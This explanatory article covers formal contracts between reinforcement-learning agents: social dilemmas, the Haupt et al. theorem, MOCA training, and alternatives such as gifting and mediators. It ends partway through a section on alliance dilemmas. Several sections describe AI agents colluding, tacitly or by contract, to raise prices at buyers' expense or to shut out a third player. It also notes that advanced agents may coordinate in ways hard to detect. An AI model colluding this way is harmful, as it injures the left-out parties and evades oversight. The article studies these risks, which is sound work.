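# Contracts between learning agents and their potential for collusion

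## What is a contract between learning agents, and when is cooperation collusion?

A contract between learning agents is a binding agreement between software agents that each pursue their own goal. It usually sets payments that depend on what each agent does. Researchers who train several agents in a shared environment study such contracts because agents that each maximise their own reward often all end up worse off than necessary. *Formal contracts mitigate social dilemmas in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Haupt, Christoffersen and Damani, 2024) tests the idea in single-move games and in simulations of traffic, pollution management and a common resource pool. A first version appeared in 2022 as *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL*.

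Cooperation is welcome in most of those settings, but less so between two shops on the same street. If the shops agree to stop undercutting each other, both earn more and their customers pay more. The shops are the signatories, the parties who must consent to the contract and whom it then binds. The customers are a left-out party, one that the contract affects but that cannot refuse it. The main question about these contracts is whether one that raises the signatories' total reward helps or harms the left-out parties.

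### Several learners in one environment

In reinforcement learning, an algorithm learns by trial and error. It tries an action, observes a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour to get more reward. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, explains the method to competition authorities in the same way in *Algorithmic Competition* (2023). The algorithm's policy is the rule it ends up with for choosing an action in each situation.

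With several learners, each one's results depend on what the others do, and the others are changing too. The standard model for this is the Markov game, which has five ingredients:

- a set of states, each a full description of the situation at one moment;
- a set of actions for each agent;
- a transition rule, which gives the probability of each next state from the current state and everyone's actions;
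- a reward function for each agent, which turns the state and everyone's actions into a number;
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which sets how much future reward counts today.

Each agent looks for the policy with the highest expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on, where rₜ is its own reward at step t. With γ at 0.9, a reward ten steps away is worth about 35% as much as the same reward now.

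When several boats fish the same lake, the state is the stock of fish, an action is the size of a catch, the transition rule describes how the stock regrows, and each boat's reward is the fish it lands. A boat that takes one more fish keeps the whole fish but bears only part of the later shortage, so every boat has reason to take too many. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey of how AI systems can go wrong in groups, describes a benchmark called GovSim that tested 15 language models on this problem and two similar ones, a common pasture and industrial pollution. The best models sustained the resource in only 54% of runs. Those models date from 2024 or earlier, so the figure is a poor guide to current ones, but better models still face the same incentive.

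### The prisoner's dilemma and its equilibrium

A social dilemma is a situation in which selfish incentives conflict with the collective good. The smallest example is the prisoner's dilemma. Police question two suspects separately, and each can cooperate with the other by keeping silent or defect by informing. The payoffs below are years in prison, written as negative numbers, with the first player's payoff listed first.

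| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
|---|---|---|
| First player cooperates | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| First player defects | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

Defecting yields 0 rather than −1 if the other player cooperates, and −2 rather than −3 if the other player defects. Defection is better by one year either way, so both players defect and serve four years in total, compared with two if both had stayed silent. Mutual silence is the joint optimum for the two prisoners, meaning the outcome with the largest total reward for a stated group. The group should always be named because the payoffs may leave out other people affected by the outcome. Here, they leave out the public, which may want robbers convicted.

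Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of this game, meaning the only set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by changing its own strategy alone. Language models mostly play it. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested six models released in 2024 and 2025 on four social dilemmas, including this one, and told each model to maximise its own points. Five of the six almost always defected. Only the oldest, GPT-4o, cooperated about half the time in most of the games. The instruction surely matters, and a model told to be considerate might well act differently. But an agent that works for a self-interested client will often have this kind of instruction.

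Games that unfold in steps need a stricter concept than Nash equilibrium, because a Nash equilibrium can rest on a threat that nobody would carry out. Suppose a shop threatens to sell at a loss if a rival opens next door, and the rival believes it and stays away. Neither can gain by changing its plan alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium. But if the rival did open, the shop would do better to share the market than to start a price war. A subgame-perfect equilibrium rules out such threats by requiring that no player could gain by deviating alone at any point of the game, including points that play never reaches. Games with contracts also unfold in steps, since one agent proposes, the others accept or refuse, and then everyone acts. Under subgame perfection, a proposer cannot get the others to sign by threatening harm that it would not choose to inflict if they refused.

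### Talking, paying, binding and signing

Agents in a social dilemma can do better if the rules let them take some step before they choose their actions. The size of the improvement depends on which steps the rules allow.

Talking alone achieves nothing in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, because the players already know everything relevant. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), a research agenda for the field, uses the game to show that cooperation can fail even with complete information. Players can make or break a promise to keep silent without penalty, and defecting after making one still shortens a player's sentence by a year.

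The players might pay each other through side payments, which are not part of the original game. This works well when only one player's behaviour has to change. In an example from Tewolde and colleagues, one player can earn at most 1, but has an action that would give the other player 10 and itself nothing. If the other promises 5 for that action, both end up with 5. The prisoner's dilemma is harder because both players have to change. Suppose the first prisoner promises the second 1.1 for staying silent. The second then stays silent, since the promise outweighs the one-year advantage of informing, but the first still has no reason to stay silent and informs. They end at −1.1 and −1.9, which is slightly better for each than the −2 they would get if both informed, but their total is −3, compared with −2 if both stayed silent. Letting both players make such promises does not reliably fix this.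 Tewolde and colleagues cite a 2005 result by the economists Matthew Jackson and Simon Wilkie in which payments that each player commits to alone fail to bring about cooperation.

An agent might also bind its own action. An unconditional commitment to cooperate is useless, even dangerous, because the other player can defect and go free. But if one prisoner can bind itself to keep silent if and only if the other does, the other gets −1 by keeping silent and −2 by defecting, so it keeps silent. Such a commitment is hard to make credible. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* suggests that, for this reason, most conditional commitments in society may need the consent of several parties, as legal contracts do.

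Finally, the agents might sign an agreement that changes everyone's rewards. A contracting augmentation is an addition to a game that lets agents propose, accept and be bound by agreements. Some agreements are action-binding contracts, which force the signatories to take the promised actions and leave the rewards unchanged. Studies of reinforcement learners mostly concern reward-transfer contracts, which leave every action open but move reward between the signatories depending on what happens. The transfers sum to zero, so the contract itself creates no new reward. In the prisoner's dilemma, a large enough transfer from any defector to its partner means that each agent maximizes its own reward by cooperating.

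In the simulations, an agent that signs a contract can't withhold the promised reward, because the environment transfers it automatically. This is a strong assumption, since a real agreement needs a court, a platform or code to enforce it.

### When "cooperate" means "charge more"

In the traveller's dilemma, one of the games in Tewolde and colleagues' benchmark, two sellers each pick a price from $2 to $5. If the prices match, each seller earns that amount. If they differ, the lower-priced seller wins customers and earns the lower price plus $2, while the higher-priced seller has to lower its price and earns the lower price minus $2.

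Suppose the sellers can choose only between the two highest prices, $5 and $4. If both charge $5, each earns 5. If one cuts to $4, it earns 6 and the other earns 2. If both charge $4, each earns 4. This is a prisoner's dilemma in which charging $5 is cooperating. With all four prices available, the same reasoning leads the sellers from $5 to $4, then to $3 and finally to $2, where they earn 4 between them instead of the 10 they could have earned at $5.

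These payoffs leave out the buyers, who benefit from having two sellers only if the sellers fail to cooperate. A designer who saw only the payoffs would conclude that the sellers have a cooperation problem and would want to help them solve it. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* argues that competition can reward effort, bring out private information and allocate resources well, and that societies therefore forbid some kinds of cooperation, such as students sharing answers in an exam.

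The same ambiguity arises with learning algorithms. *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026) proves that learners end at the competitive price in a standard two-seller market, which is good for buyers, if they consistently avoid dominated actions, meaning those that do worse than some other action whatever the rival does. But it adds that cooperation between independent agents is highly desirable in autonomous navigation, network routing and resource allocation. When a contract rewrites payoffs, the only information it can use to distinguish these settings is in the payoffs themselves. On paper, then, a contract that solves the prisoners' dilemma also solves the sellers' dilemma, and measuring what buyers lose requires a model of demand.

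### Telling collusion from other cooperation

Collusion is cooperation among some parties at the expense of others. Several definitions add conditions. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* notes that collusion is usually secretive and often breaks a law or ethical standard, and *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) treats it as a coordinated departure from prescribed rules. These conditions fit cartels well but fit a signed contract between agents less well, since the contract may be open and the rules of the environment may allow it.

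A test based on outcomes applies more widely. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) treats agents as colluding when they earn more than in the one-round Nash equilibrium and a third party's welfare is lower than in that equilibrium. Its formal definition also requires a punishment scheme that keeps the agents from deviating. A contract doesn't need this scheme because it changes the rewards directly, but the welfare comparison still applies.

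*Gaming and Cooperation in Federated Learning* (2025) proposes a single number instead, the Price of Cooperation:

(W with cooperation − W without) ÷ |W without|

W is welfare, and a positive result counts as benign cooperation while a negative one counts as harmful. The result depends on whose welfare W includes. If it includes only the two sellers, moving from $2 to $5 scores (10 − 4) ÷ 4 = 1.5, a high score that ignores the buyers. Even with the buyers included, the measure can class a deal that harms them as benign. If the sellers gain 6 and the buyers lose 4, the total rises, although the buyers are worse off and never agreed to the deal. For contracts between agents, it seems better to track left-out parties' welfare separately and compare it with what they would have had without the contract. Those parties can also gain, as when two factories sign a contract to cut pollution and the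 village downstream benefits.

In markets there is a further distinction, between tacit and explicit collusion. Suppose the two sellers meet every day, can charge only $4 or $5, and both start at $5. Each plans to answer any cut by charging $4 for ever. A seller that holds its price earns 5 a day. One that cuts earns 6 once and 4 a day afterwards. Holding is at least as good when

5 ÷ (1 − γ) ≥ 6 + 4γ ÷ (1 − γ),

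which works out to γ ≥ ½. The threat is not empty either, because once both expect $4, neither gains by charging anything else. So two reasonably patient sellers can keep the price up without a contract or even a message. This is tacit collusion: expected reactions to price cuts hold prices above the competitive level, and no agreement exists. Explicit collusion rests on an agreement.

Explicit and tacit collusion can cost buyers the same amount, but the law treats them differently. According to the OECD's *Unilateral Disclosure of Information with Anticompetitive Effects (e.g. through Press Announcements)* (2012), almost every jurisdiction condemns explicit cartels, while purely tacit collusion is generally no violation. Communication between sellers is harder to classify. It is useless in a single prisoner's dilemma, but sellers who meet repeatedly may be able to sustain many different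 prices, and talking can help them settle on one. In 1992 the US Department of Justice sued eight airlines over a shared fare system in which they could announce future increases and withdraw them before they took effect. The department argued that this amounted to a private conversation about fares, and the case ended in a consent decree that restricted the practice.

According to the same OECD paper, colluding firms need a common policy, a way to monitor whether the others follow it, and a way to enforce it. A reward-transfer contract would supply all three, since its terms are the policy and the environment observes the actions and makes the transfers. This is an inference from how the contracts work, and it does not show whether learning agents would find and sign such a contract in a market.

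The law distinguishes explicit agreements from tacit collusion, and software can be involved in either. The OECD's *Algorithmic pricing and competition in G7 jurisdictions* (2025) describes an ordinary cartel in which two sellers of posters on Amazon's UK marketplace agreed not to undercut each other and used pricing software to carry out the agreement. The paper lists tacit collusion through autonomous learning as a separate concern. According to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, the distinction may blur for more advanced agents, because they can communicate in ways very different from ours and a common cause can lead them to make matching choices without exchanging messages.

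A signed contract is at least an agreement that someone can find and read. It is less clear whether the law would attribute it to the firms when no person proposed it or knew of it. Some respondents to a British consultation that the OECD described in 2023 doubted that a test based on communication between competitors would be enough where humans are not directly involved.

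## How do contracts lead self-interested learning agents to cooperate?

A reward-transfer contract makes cooperation the selfish choice by penalising defection. Phillip Christoffersen, Andreas Haupt, Mehul Damani and Dylan Hadfield-Menell worked this out for learning agents in *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL*, a 2023 conference paper, and in the 2024 journal version by Haupt and colleagues. Their method changes only the rules around the agents. Each agent still maximises its own reward and isn't taught to care about the others.

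### From proposal to payment

Before play begins, one agent proposes a contract from an allowed set, and each of the others accepts or refuses it. If any agent refuses, they all play the original game for the original rewards. If all accept, the environment adjusts each agent's reward at every step as the contract requires.

Formally, a contract is a function θ. For every state s and every joint action a (the list of what all the agents do in that step), it gives one number per agent, and the numbers cancel out:

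θ₁(s, a) + θ₂(s, a) + … + θₙ(s, a) = 0.

Under the contract, agent i earns rᵢ(s, a) + θᵢ(s, a) instead of rᵢ(s, a). It receives reward from the others when θᵢ is positive and gives reward to them when θᵢ is negative. Because the terms can depend on the state, a contract between two fishing boats could require a boat to give the other 3 units of reward for every catch it takes while the stock is low, and nothing while fish are plentiful.

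A contract can also include a signing payment, made as soon as the contract takes effect. This payment happens before the agents choose their actions, so it doesn't influence those actions. It only determines how the agents split the benefit of the deal.

If the state includes the contract in force, the game with contracts is also a Markov game. Agents can then use an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm to learn to propose and accept contracts by trial and error, as they learn their other actions.

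### A fine of 1.5 in the prisoner's dilemma

Suppose the two prisoners sign a contract under which anyone who informs pays the other 1.5. The payoffs become:

| | Second player stays silent | Second player informs |
|---|---|---|
| First player stays silent | −1, −1 | −1.5, −1.5 |
| First player informs | −1.5, −1.5 | −2, −2 |

If only one prisoner informs, it goes free but pays its partner 1.5, which raises the partner's reward from −3 to −1.5. If both inform, the two fines cancel. Each prisoner now does better by staying silent, whatever the other does. It gets −1 rather than −1.5 if the other is silent, and −1.5 rather than −2 if the other informs. The contract doesn't change the prisoners' combined reward in any of the four outcomes (−2, −3, −3 and −4), because the fine only moves reward from one prisoner to the other.

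Any fine above 1 would have this effect, since informing saves a prisoner exactly one year. With a fine of 0.5, both prisoners would still inform, because a prisoner who informed on a silent partner would end up at −0.5, which is better than −1.

The method requires that the environment can move rewards freely between agents. This is possible for learning agents because their rewards are numbers, whereas real prisoners can't transfer years in prison. The method also assumes that a unit of reward is worth the same to whoever holds it. Tewolde and colleagues point out that this assumption often fails outside simulations, for example when someone gives away an object they are attached to and the recipient values it much less.

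### What the theorem guarantees

Haupt and colleagues prove a result far more general than the prisoner's dilemma example, which has two players, one move and a fine worked out in advance. In every fully observable Markov game, if the set of allowed contracts is rich enough, every subgame-perfect equilibrium of the game with contracts leads to the agents' joint optimum, so they cannot get stuck in a bad equilibrium.

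The guarantee rests on four conditions:

- All agents observe the state and each other's actions.
- Only one agent proposes.
- The set of allowed contracts is rich enough to put a price on any departure from the joint optimum.
- The transfers can be large enough to outweigh whatever an agent could gain by such a departure.

The last condition can require a large fine in long games. Suppose rewards lie between −1 and 1 at each step and γ is 0.9. An agent's total discounted reward then lies between −10 and 10, so one wrong action might in principle gain it as much as 20. A fine certain to deter it may have to be many times larger than any single-step reward. Most games would need a much smaller fine, but a designer who caps the fine at the size of an ordinary reward loses the guarantee.

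The agents in the game are all signatories, so the optimum in the theorem takes no account of left-out parties.

### Why the proof works

The proof concerns the maximum reward that the proposer can get. The proposer is agent 1, and W is the largest total reward that all the agents can achieve together. Each other agent i has an outside option vᵢ, the reward it expects if somebody refuses the contract and everyone plays the original game. The proof assumes that these values are the same whichever contract the agents refuse.

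No agent signs a contract that leaves it with less than its outside option. The transfers sum to zero, so a contract cannot raise the total above W either. The proposer therefore gets at most what remains after the others have received their outside options:

W − (v₂ + v₃ + … + vₙ).

The following contract reaches this cap. The proposer works out the joint plan that yields W and sets a fine for departing from it, heavy enough that following the plan is each agent's best choice. It then sets payments on signing so that each of the others gets exactly the value of its outside option. They have no reason to refuse, and the proposer gets everything else.

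The proposer must therefore get the full cap in any equilibrium. If it got less, it could switch to a contract of this kind, offer each of the others slightly more than their outside option so that they strictly prefer to sign, and still get more than before. The others never accept less than their outside options, so the proposer can reach the cap only when the total is W. Equilibrium play must therefore maximise the total.

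The proposer tries to maximize the total because it keeps whatever is left after the others receive a fixed share, not because it cares about their welfare.

In the journal version, Haupt and colleagues extend the result beyond ideal conditions, showing that richer sets of contracts lead to higher welfare for contract spaces in general, even when agents see only part of the state. The reasoning about the cap suggests why. Adding a contract doesn't change the outside options, so proposers switch to it only if it leaves them more, which requires a larger total. A designer who can't allow every possible contract can still expect some benefit from allowing more of them, provided that the agents can find the good ones.

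### The proposer keeps the whole gain

In the prisoner's dilemma, each prisoner's outside option is −2 and the largest total payoff is also −2, so the first prisoner can get at most −2 − (−2) = 0. It can get this by proposing the fine of 1.5 together with a payment of 1 from the second prisoner on signing. Both then stay silent, and the first ends up with −1 + 1 = 0 and the second with −1 − 1 = −2.

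The second prisoner is no better off than it would be without contracts, but it still signs in equilibrium because refusing would also leave it at −2. With more agents, the division becomes more unequal. For example, if five boats would each earn 6 without an agreement and could earn 50 in total with one, the proposer takes 50 − 24 = 26 and the other four still earn 6 each.

A contract can therefore be optimal for the signatories as a group while giving most of them none of the gain. The theorem concerns only the total, not whether it is divided fairly, and who gets the gain depends on who has the right to propose the contract. People might refuse such a deal out of spite, but an agent that cares only about its own reward would not.

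The more recent *Fair Contracts in Principal-Agent Games with Heterogeneous Types* (Tłuczek, Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2026) tries to change this division by having an outside party, whose goal includes fairness, write the contract. This party offers all the agents the same linear contract, in which payments rise in proportion to results, and each agent may reject it. In a social dilemma that unfolds over many steps, the outside party learned contracts that evened out the agents' rewards without lowering overall performance. So the lopsided division comes from letting a selfish agent write the terms and isn't inherent to contracts.

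### Several proposers can spoil the result

*Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* gives an example in which the guarantee fails when every agent can propose a contract. A simple variant of the prisoner's dilemma shows how that can happen. Suppose the prisoners can each write a contract at the same time, and a contract takes effect only if they both write the same one. If each expects the other to write nothing, neither can bring about a contract alone. They both inform, as before, and this is now an equilibrium of the game with contracts.

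The two prisoners also disagree about which contract to write, since each prefers the one that gives it 0 and the other −2. This conflict doesn't arise when only one prisoner can propose a contract, because the other can only accept or reject it.

A procedure for picking one of the proposed contracts helps agents cooperate. In Tewolde and colleagues' set-up, every player proposes a contract, the players select one, and it binds only if all accept it. They argue that cooperation is then a subgame perfect equilibrium. This claim is weaker than the theorem's because it establishes that a good equilibrium exists but doesn't rule out bad ones.

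Without any such procedure, the range of possible outcomes can be enormous. In *Contingent Transfers as an Incentive for Cooperation in Noncooperative Games*, economists Pradeep Dubey and Siddhartha Sahi (2024) study players who agree on transfers that depend on the outcome of a game. They find that such transfers can make everyone better off than in a given starting equilibrium, but may also sustain what they call an "embarrassingly large" set of equilibria. Repeated games have the same problem. When almost anything can be an equilibrium, the theory shows that the players could cooperate but doesn't predict that they will.

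### Teaching agents to use contracts

The theorem describes equilibria but doesn't show that learning agents will reach them. They may well not if they have to learn which contracts to sign and how to act under them at the same time. A contract is worth signing only if the agents will behave differently under it, and they can't learn to do that under a contract they never sign. Early in training, agents act almost at random, so signing a good contract may produce results as poor as refusing it. An agent whose first few contracts go badly may learn to refuse all of them and never discover what it could gain from them.

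*Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* proposes a training method called MOCA (Multi-Objective Contract Augmentation Learning), which splits training into two phases.

In the first phase, the training procedure imposes contracts picked at random from the allowed set, and the agents learn how to act under each. Every agent receives the terms as part of its input, so a single policy covers the whole range of contracts. The idea comes from multi-objective reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns one policy for many mixtures of goals and someone later tells it which to pursue.

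In the second phase, the agents keep those policies and learn to propose and accept contracts. Each contract now has a fairly stable value. An agent that proposes one sees how experienced players behave under it, and an agent deciding whether to accept can compare the result with what it gets after refusing.

MOCA solves an exploration problem, but in the first phase of training the designer imposes contracts on agents that have not agreed to them. This causes no difficulty when one team trains all the agents in a simulator, but it would be harder to arrange among agents that different firms train separately. Those agents would have to gain the same experience another way, perhaps by simulating their counterparts.

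The set of allowed contracts was also much smaller than the one in the theorem. The designer chose the kind of event that triggers a payment, such as harvesting where the stock is thin, and the agents settled the amount. Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev (2023), in *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, criticise the method for this and call learning both the conditions and the amounts an open problem. Haupt and colleagues describe a trade-off in which a larger set contains better contracts, but agents need more exploration to find them.

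### What the experiments found

The experiments covered two single-move games, including Public Goods, and three simulations, including a common-pool resource domain called Harvest. The researchers trained groups of two, four and eight agents, and repeated training five times for each setting.

They compared MOCA with four alternatives. In joint training, one learner controls all the agents and maximises their total reward, which shows roughly what the agents could achieve without conflicts of interest. In separate training, selfish agents learn without any contracts. In gifting, the selfish agents can give reward to one another during play. In plain contracting, the agents use the same contracts as in MOCA but learn to negotiate and to act at the same time.

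MOCA generally reached a higher total reward than the other methods that leave the agents selfish, except in Harvest with two agents and in Public Goods. The comparison with plain contracting is the most informative because the agents had the same contracts available in both cases. It suggests that agents need help finding a good equilibrium even when one exists.

In the Public Goods game, larger groups need larger fines to make cooperation worthwhile for each agent if the growth rate of the common pot stays the same. Each agent decides how much to put into the pot, which grows before being split equally. Suppose it grows by 20%. With two agents, an agent who puts in 1 gets back 0.6 and loses 0.4. With eight agents, the contributor gets back only 0.15 and loses 0.85. The group gains 0.2 in both cases. The fine for each unit withheld must therefore exceed 0.4 with two agents and 0.85 with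 eight to make contributing better for the agent than withholding. A contract that caps the fine between those amounts could work for two agents but fail for eight.

Each setting was run only five times, and reinforcement learning results can vary a good deal between runs. The learners were also tiny by the standards of late 2026, so the experiments are weak evidence of what current models would do with a contract. They do show that selfish learners could find and sign useful contracts when someone else had chosen the general form of the terms and arranged the training to suit.

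In *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ivanov, Dütting and colleagues (2024) train an outside payer to learn which behaviour to reward and how much to offer. (Economists call this payer a principal, although the agents here don't act on its behalf.) The payer can give reward but not take it away, and in the basic model it sees the results of an agent's action but not the action itself. The method alternates between finding the agent's best response to the current payments and finding the best payments given how the agent responds. In a game of T steps with known rules, it reaches a subgame-perfect equilibrium after at most T + 1 rounds.

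They then tested a learned version in the Coin Game, where a red and a blue agent collect red and blue coins on a 7-by-7 grid for 50 steps. A coin is worth five times as much to the agent of the same colour, so together the agents do best if each leaves the other's coins alone. The payer tries to achieve this while paying as little as possible. For comparison, the researchers hand-wrote a simpler payment rule modelled on the contracts of Christoffersen and his co-authors. With the same amount of subsidy, it led to significantly lower welfare than the learned payments. The choice of conditions evidently matters a great deal, but the comparison used outside subsidies, so it doesn't directly test contracts whose transfers sum to zero.

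### Which part of a contract does the work?

In a reward-transfer contract, payments depend on the agents' actions, the payer can't back out, and the contract takes effect only if everyone agrees. Other methods have only some of these features.

| Method | Do payments depend on actions? | Can the payer back out? | Must everyone agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gifting | Only if the giver chooses so each time | Yes | No |
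| Learned incentives (LIO) | Yes | Yes, by changing its incentives | No |
| Unilateral promises | Yes | No | No |
| Reward-transfer contract | Yes | No | Yes |

Gifting, which dates to 2020 work by Andrei Lupu and Doina Precup, gives each agent an extra action that transfers reward to another agent. *Emergent Cooperation in Quantum Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Using Communication* (2026) describes two variants. In zero-sum gifting, the giver loses what the recipient gains, and there is no limit on how often it can give. In budget gifting, each agent has a fixed allowance per episode that it can use only for gifts, so giving doesn't reduce the giver's own reward.

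Zero-sum gifting cannot help in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. Once both prisoners have chosen, a gift lowers the giver's reward and brings nothing in return, so a selfish prisoner never gives one. Its partner knows this and informs. Over many rounds, gifts might still train the other agent to cooperate, but only if the giver continues long enough for the other agent to learn, and at each step the giver would earn more by stopping. In the budget variant, gifts don't reduce the giver's reward, so it has no selfish reason to give them to the right agent.

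In Learning to Incentivize Others (LIO), which Jiachen Yang and colleagues introduced in 2020, agents explicitly train one another. Each agent learns a function that rewards the others for their actions, and adjusts this function by working out how the rewards will change the others' next learning step. This gives an agent a reason to reward others now so that they behave better later. But the agent needs a model of how the others learn, and the method can fail if they learn differently.

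Researchers have kept improving on these peer incentives. *Emergent cooperation from mutual acknowledgment exchange in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2024) has agents exchange acknowledgment tokens using only local information. It reports significantly more cooperation than earlier peer-incentive methods in three social dilemmas, and tests what happens when messages get lost or agents depart from the protocol. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) proposes a method called DRIVE for environments in which the rewards change. None of these methods depends on binding agreements, so they are easier to use where no court or platform can enforce one, but they lack a guarantee like the theorem's.

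#### Binding promises without consent

Binding promises that don't require everyone's consent are not enough to secure cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, according to a 2005 result by Jackson and Wilkie. A slightly different version of the game shows why. Suppose two players earn 2 each if both cooperate and 0 each if both defect, while a lone defector earns 4 and its partner loses 1.

Promises seem at first to make cooperation the best choice for each player, whatever the other does. Suppose each commits to pay the other 2.5 for cooperating. A player who defects on a cooperating partner earns 4 but owes 2.5, which leaves 1.5, less than the 2 from mutual cooperation. A player facing a defector gets −1 + 2.5 = 1.5 by cooperating and 0 by defecting.

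The problem arises earlier, when the players choose what to promise. The first player can instead commit to return any money the second pays it, which cancels the second's promise, and to pay the second 1.1 for cooperating. Defecting is now the first player's best action whatever the second does. The second player expects this and cooperates, because cooperating earns it −1 + 1.1 = 0.1 and defecting earns it 0. The first player then earns 4 − 1.1 = 2.9, more than the 2 it earned before. The second player could do the same, so a pair of promises that supports mutual cooperation is not stable.

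An agent profits from paying its partner to cooperate while defecting itself only in games where a lone defector gains more than its partner needs in compensation. In the prison example, informing on a silent partner saves one year, but buying that partner's silence costs slightly more than 1, so the agent gains nothing.

When a contract needs everyone's consent, the first player can't keep the second's promise while rewriting its own, because both promises are terms of one agreement. To change the terms, it has to propose a different contract, which the second player can refuse. Putting both promises in one agreement that everyone must accept therefore seems to be the most important feature, more so than the payments or even the fact that they bind. Economic theory offers some further support, since requiring the recipient to accept each payment can also restore efficient equilibria in two-stage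 games.

Whether payments between players can support cooperation depends on the exact rules. *Equilibrium with Internal Transfers* (2026) studies games in which players set up payments to one another but can withdraw them before they act. It constructs a two-player game with a single joint optimum that no payment plan can support as a Nash equilibrium. Its positive result requires a weaker kind of equilibrium, in which a player may change any one decision but not several together. This excludes withdrawing a payment and then also acting differently. A signed contract also prevents that combination, because a signatory can no longer withdraw the payment.

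The experiments with MOCA can't settle the question on their own. Gifting differs from contracting in all three respects, so its weaker results could be due to any of them. To isolate the role of consent, the researchers would have needed a baseline in which agents make binding promises one-sidedly. Researchers have since studied payment policies of that kind in auctions, where they can steer no-regret learners. These learners' long-run average payoff is at least that of the best fixed action in hindsight.

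#### Assuming cooperation and sharing the proceeds

Coco-Q, a 2013 algorithm by Eric Sodomka and colleagues, starts by assuming that two agents will maximise their total reward, then uses side payments to divide it. Each agent gets half of the largest possible total, plus or minus an adjustment for bargaining strength. The adjustment is the value of a second game in which each agent's payoff is half the amount by which its reward exceeds the other's.

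In the prisoner's dilemma, half the total payoff is −1. The competitive game, in which each agent tries to outscore the other, is symmetric and has a value of 0, so both agents end up with −1. A single selfish proposer would instead get 0 and leave its partner with −2. The even division is attractive, but Coco-Q doesn't explain why a selfish agent would accept it rather than hold out for more. The contracting approach derives cooperation from each agent's self-interest, but its result is much less even.

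#### Handing over the decision

Agents can also solve a social dilemma without paying each other, by using a mediator, an extra agent that acts on behalf of everyone who opts in. In the prisoner's dilemma, the mediator could stay silent for both prisoners if both hand over their decision. If only one does, it could inform on the other on that prisoner's behalf.

Handing over the decision is then never worse than informing. If the other prisoner has also handed over, the result is −1 rather than −2. If the other acts alone, the mediator informs on the prisoner's behalf, so the result is the same as informing directly. The mediator needs no power over anyone who stays out, and it protects those who opt in from being exploited. Dov Monderer and Moshe Tennenholtz had already shown that a mediator of this kind can always reach the joint optimum in symmetric games, where all players are in the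 same position.

Ivanov and colleagues trained the mediator together with the agents, so nobody had to work out its rule in advance. They tested it on variants of the prisoner's dilemma and of a public-goods game. When the mediator simply maximised the total reward of those who had opted in, agents sometimes refused to join, because its plans didn't suit them or they could do better by staying out and exploiting those who had joined. The researchers fixed this by adding constraints to the mediator's training that made joining worthwhile. They also varied how long agents had to stay after joining, and found that longer commitments gave the mediator more power to raise the total reward.

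Mediators are similar to action-binding contracts, since both control the agents' actions without changing their rewards. This is a limitation when the best joint outcome requires a sacrifice from one agent. For example, if traffic flows best when one car waits for all the others, a mediator can't compensate that car for its lost time, so the car may prefer not to use the mediator. A reward-transfer contract can compensate the waiting car by transferring reward to it from the other cars.

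Both devices require terms precise enough for a mechanism to carry out exactly. Agreements in ordinary language are less exact. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) models them as a free-text negotiation between two players with private information about their preferences or surroundings, followed by a stage in which the players perform the contract. Private information violates the theorem's first condition, so the guarantee doesn't cover contracts that language models negotiate this way.

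## What happens to players left out of the agreement?

Some of the players can gain a lot from an agreement that takes reward from the rest. The theorem on reward-transfer contracts doesn't cover this case, because it applies only when every player signs. In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is another's loss, no contract can raise the total reward, so a contract can benefit all its signatories only if it leaves someone out.

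Two players in a zero-sum game have nothing to agree on, but with three players, any two can gain by joining forces against the third, provided they can trust each other. In *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2020) gave reinforcement learners contracts in games of this kind.

### The alliance dilemma

An alliance dilemma is a social dilemma between two players in a larger zero-sum game. It appears in the two players' payoffs when the strategies of all the other players are fixed.

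In a game called Matching, three players each choose one of two actions, say heads or tails. If all three match, each gets ⅓. If one differs from the others, it gets nothing and the others get ½ each. The payoffs always add up to 1, which is equivalent to zero-sum for strategic purposes. Suppose the third player always picks heads. The other two then face this game:

| | Second player picks tails | Second player picks heads |
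|---|---|---|
| First player picks tails | ½, ½ | 0, ½ |
| First player picks heads | ½, 0 | ⅓, ⅓ |

The pair do best by both picking tails, which shuts out the third player. But a player who picks tails alone gets nothing, and a player never gets less from heads than from tails, whatever the partner does. In simulations, the two learners settled on heads unless they started out both picking tails. When they settled on heads, the third player kept its ⅓ without needing any special strategy.

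Matching involves only fear of being let down, since a player gains nothing by betraying a partner who picks tails. The game Odd One Out adds greed. A player who differs from the other two takes the whole prize, and all three share it if they match. The third player again always picked heads. The other two could have earned ⅜ of the prize each, on average, by each picking heads three-quarters of the time, but both learned to pick tails every time, which made the third player the odd one out and gave it the whole prize.

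To estimate how common alliance dilemmas are, Hughes and colleagues drew 1,000 random symmetric games with three players and two actions. For each game they tried 11 strategies for the fixed player, ranging from always choosing one action to always choosing the other. At least one of these strategies created an alliance dilemma in 54% of the games, and the dilemmas were more common when the fixed player was more predictable. The percentage depends on how the researchers drew the games, so it is weak evidence of how often alliance dilemmas occur elsewhere, but it does show that they don't require a carefully contrived game.

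### Five chips to give or discard

Gifting is a longer game with the same problem. Three players each start with five chips of their own colour. On each turn, a player must take one of these and either give it to another player or discard it. After 15 turns, nobody has any of their own chips left, and the player who has received the most chips gets a reward of 1. Players who tie for first share the reward equally.

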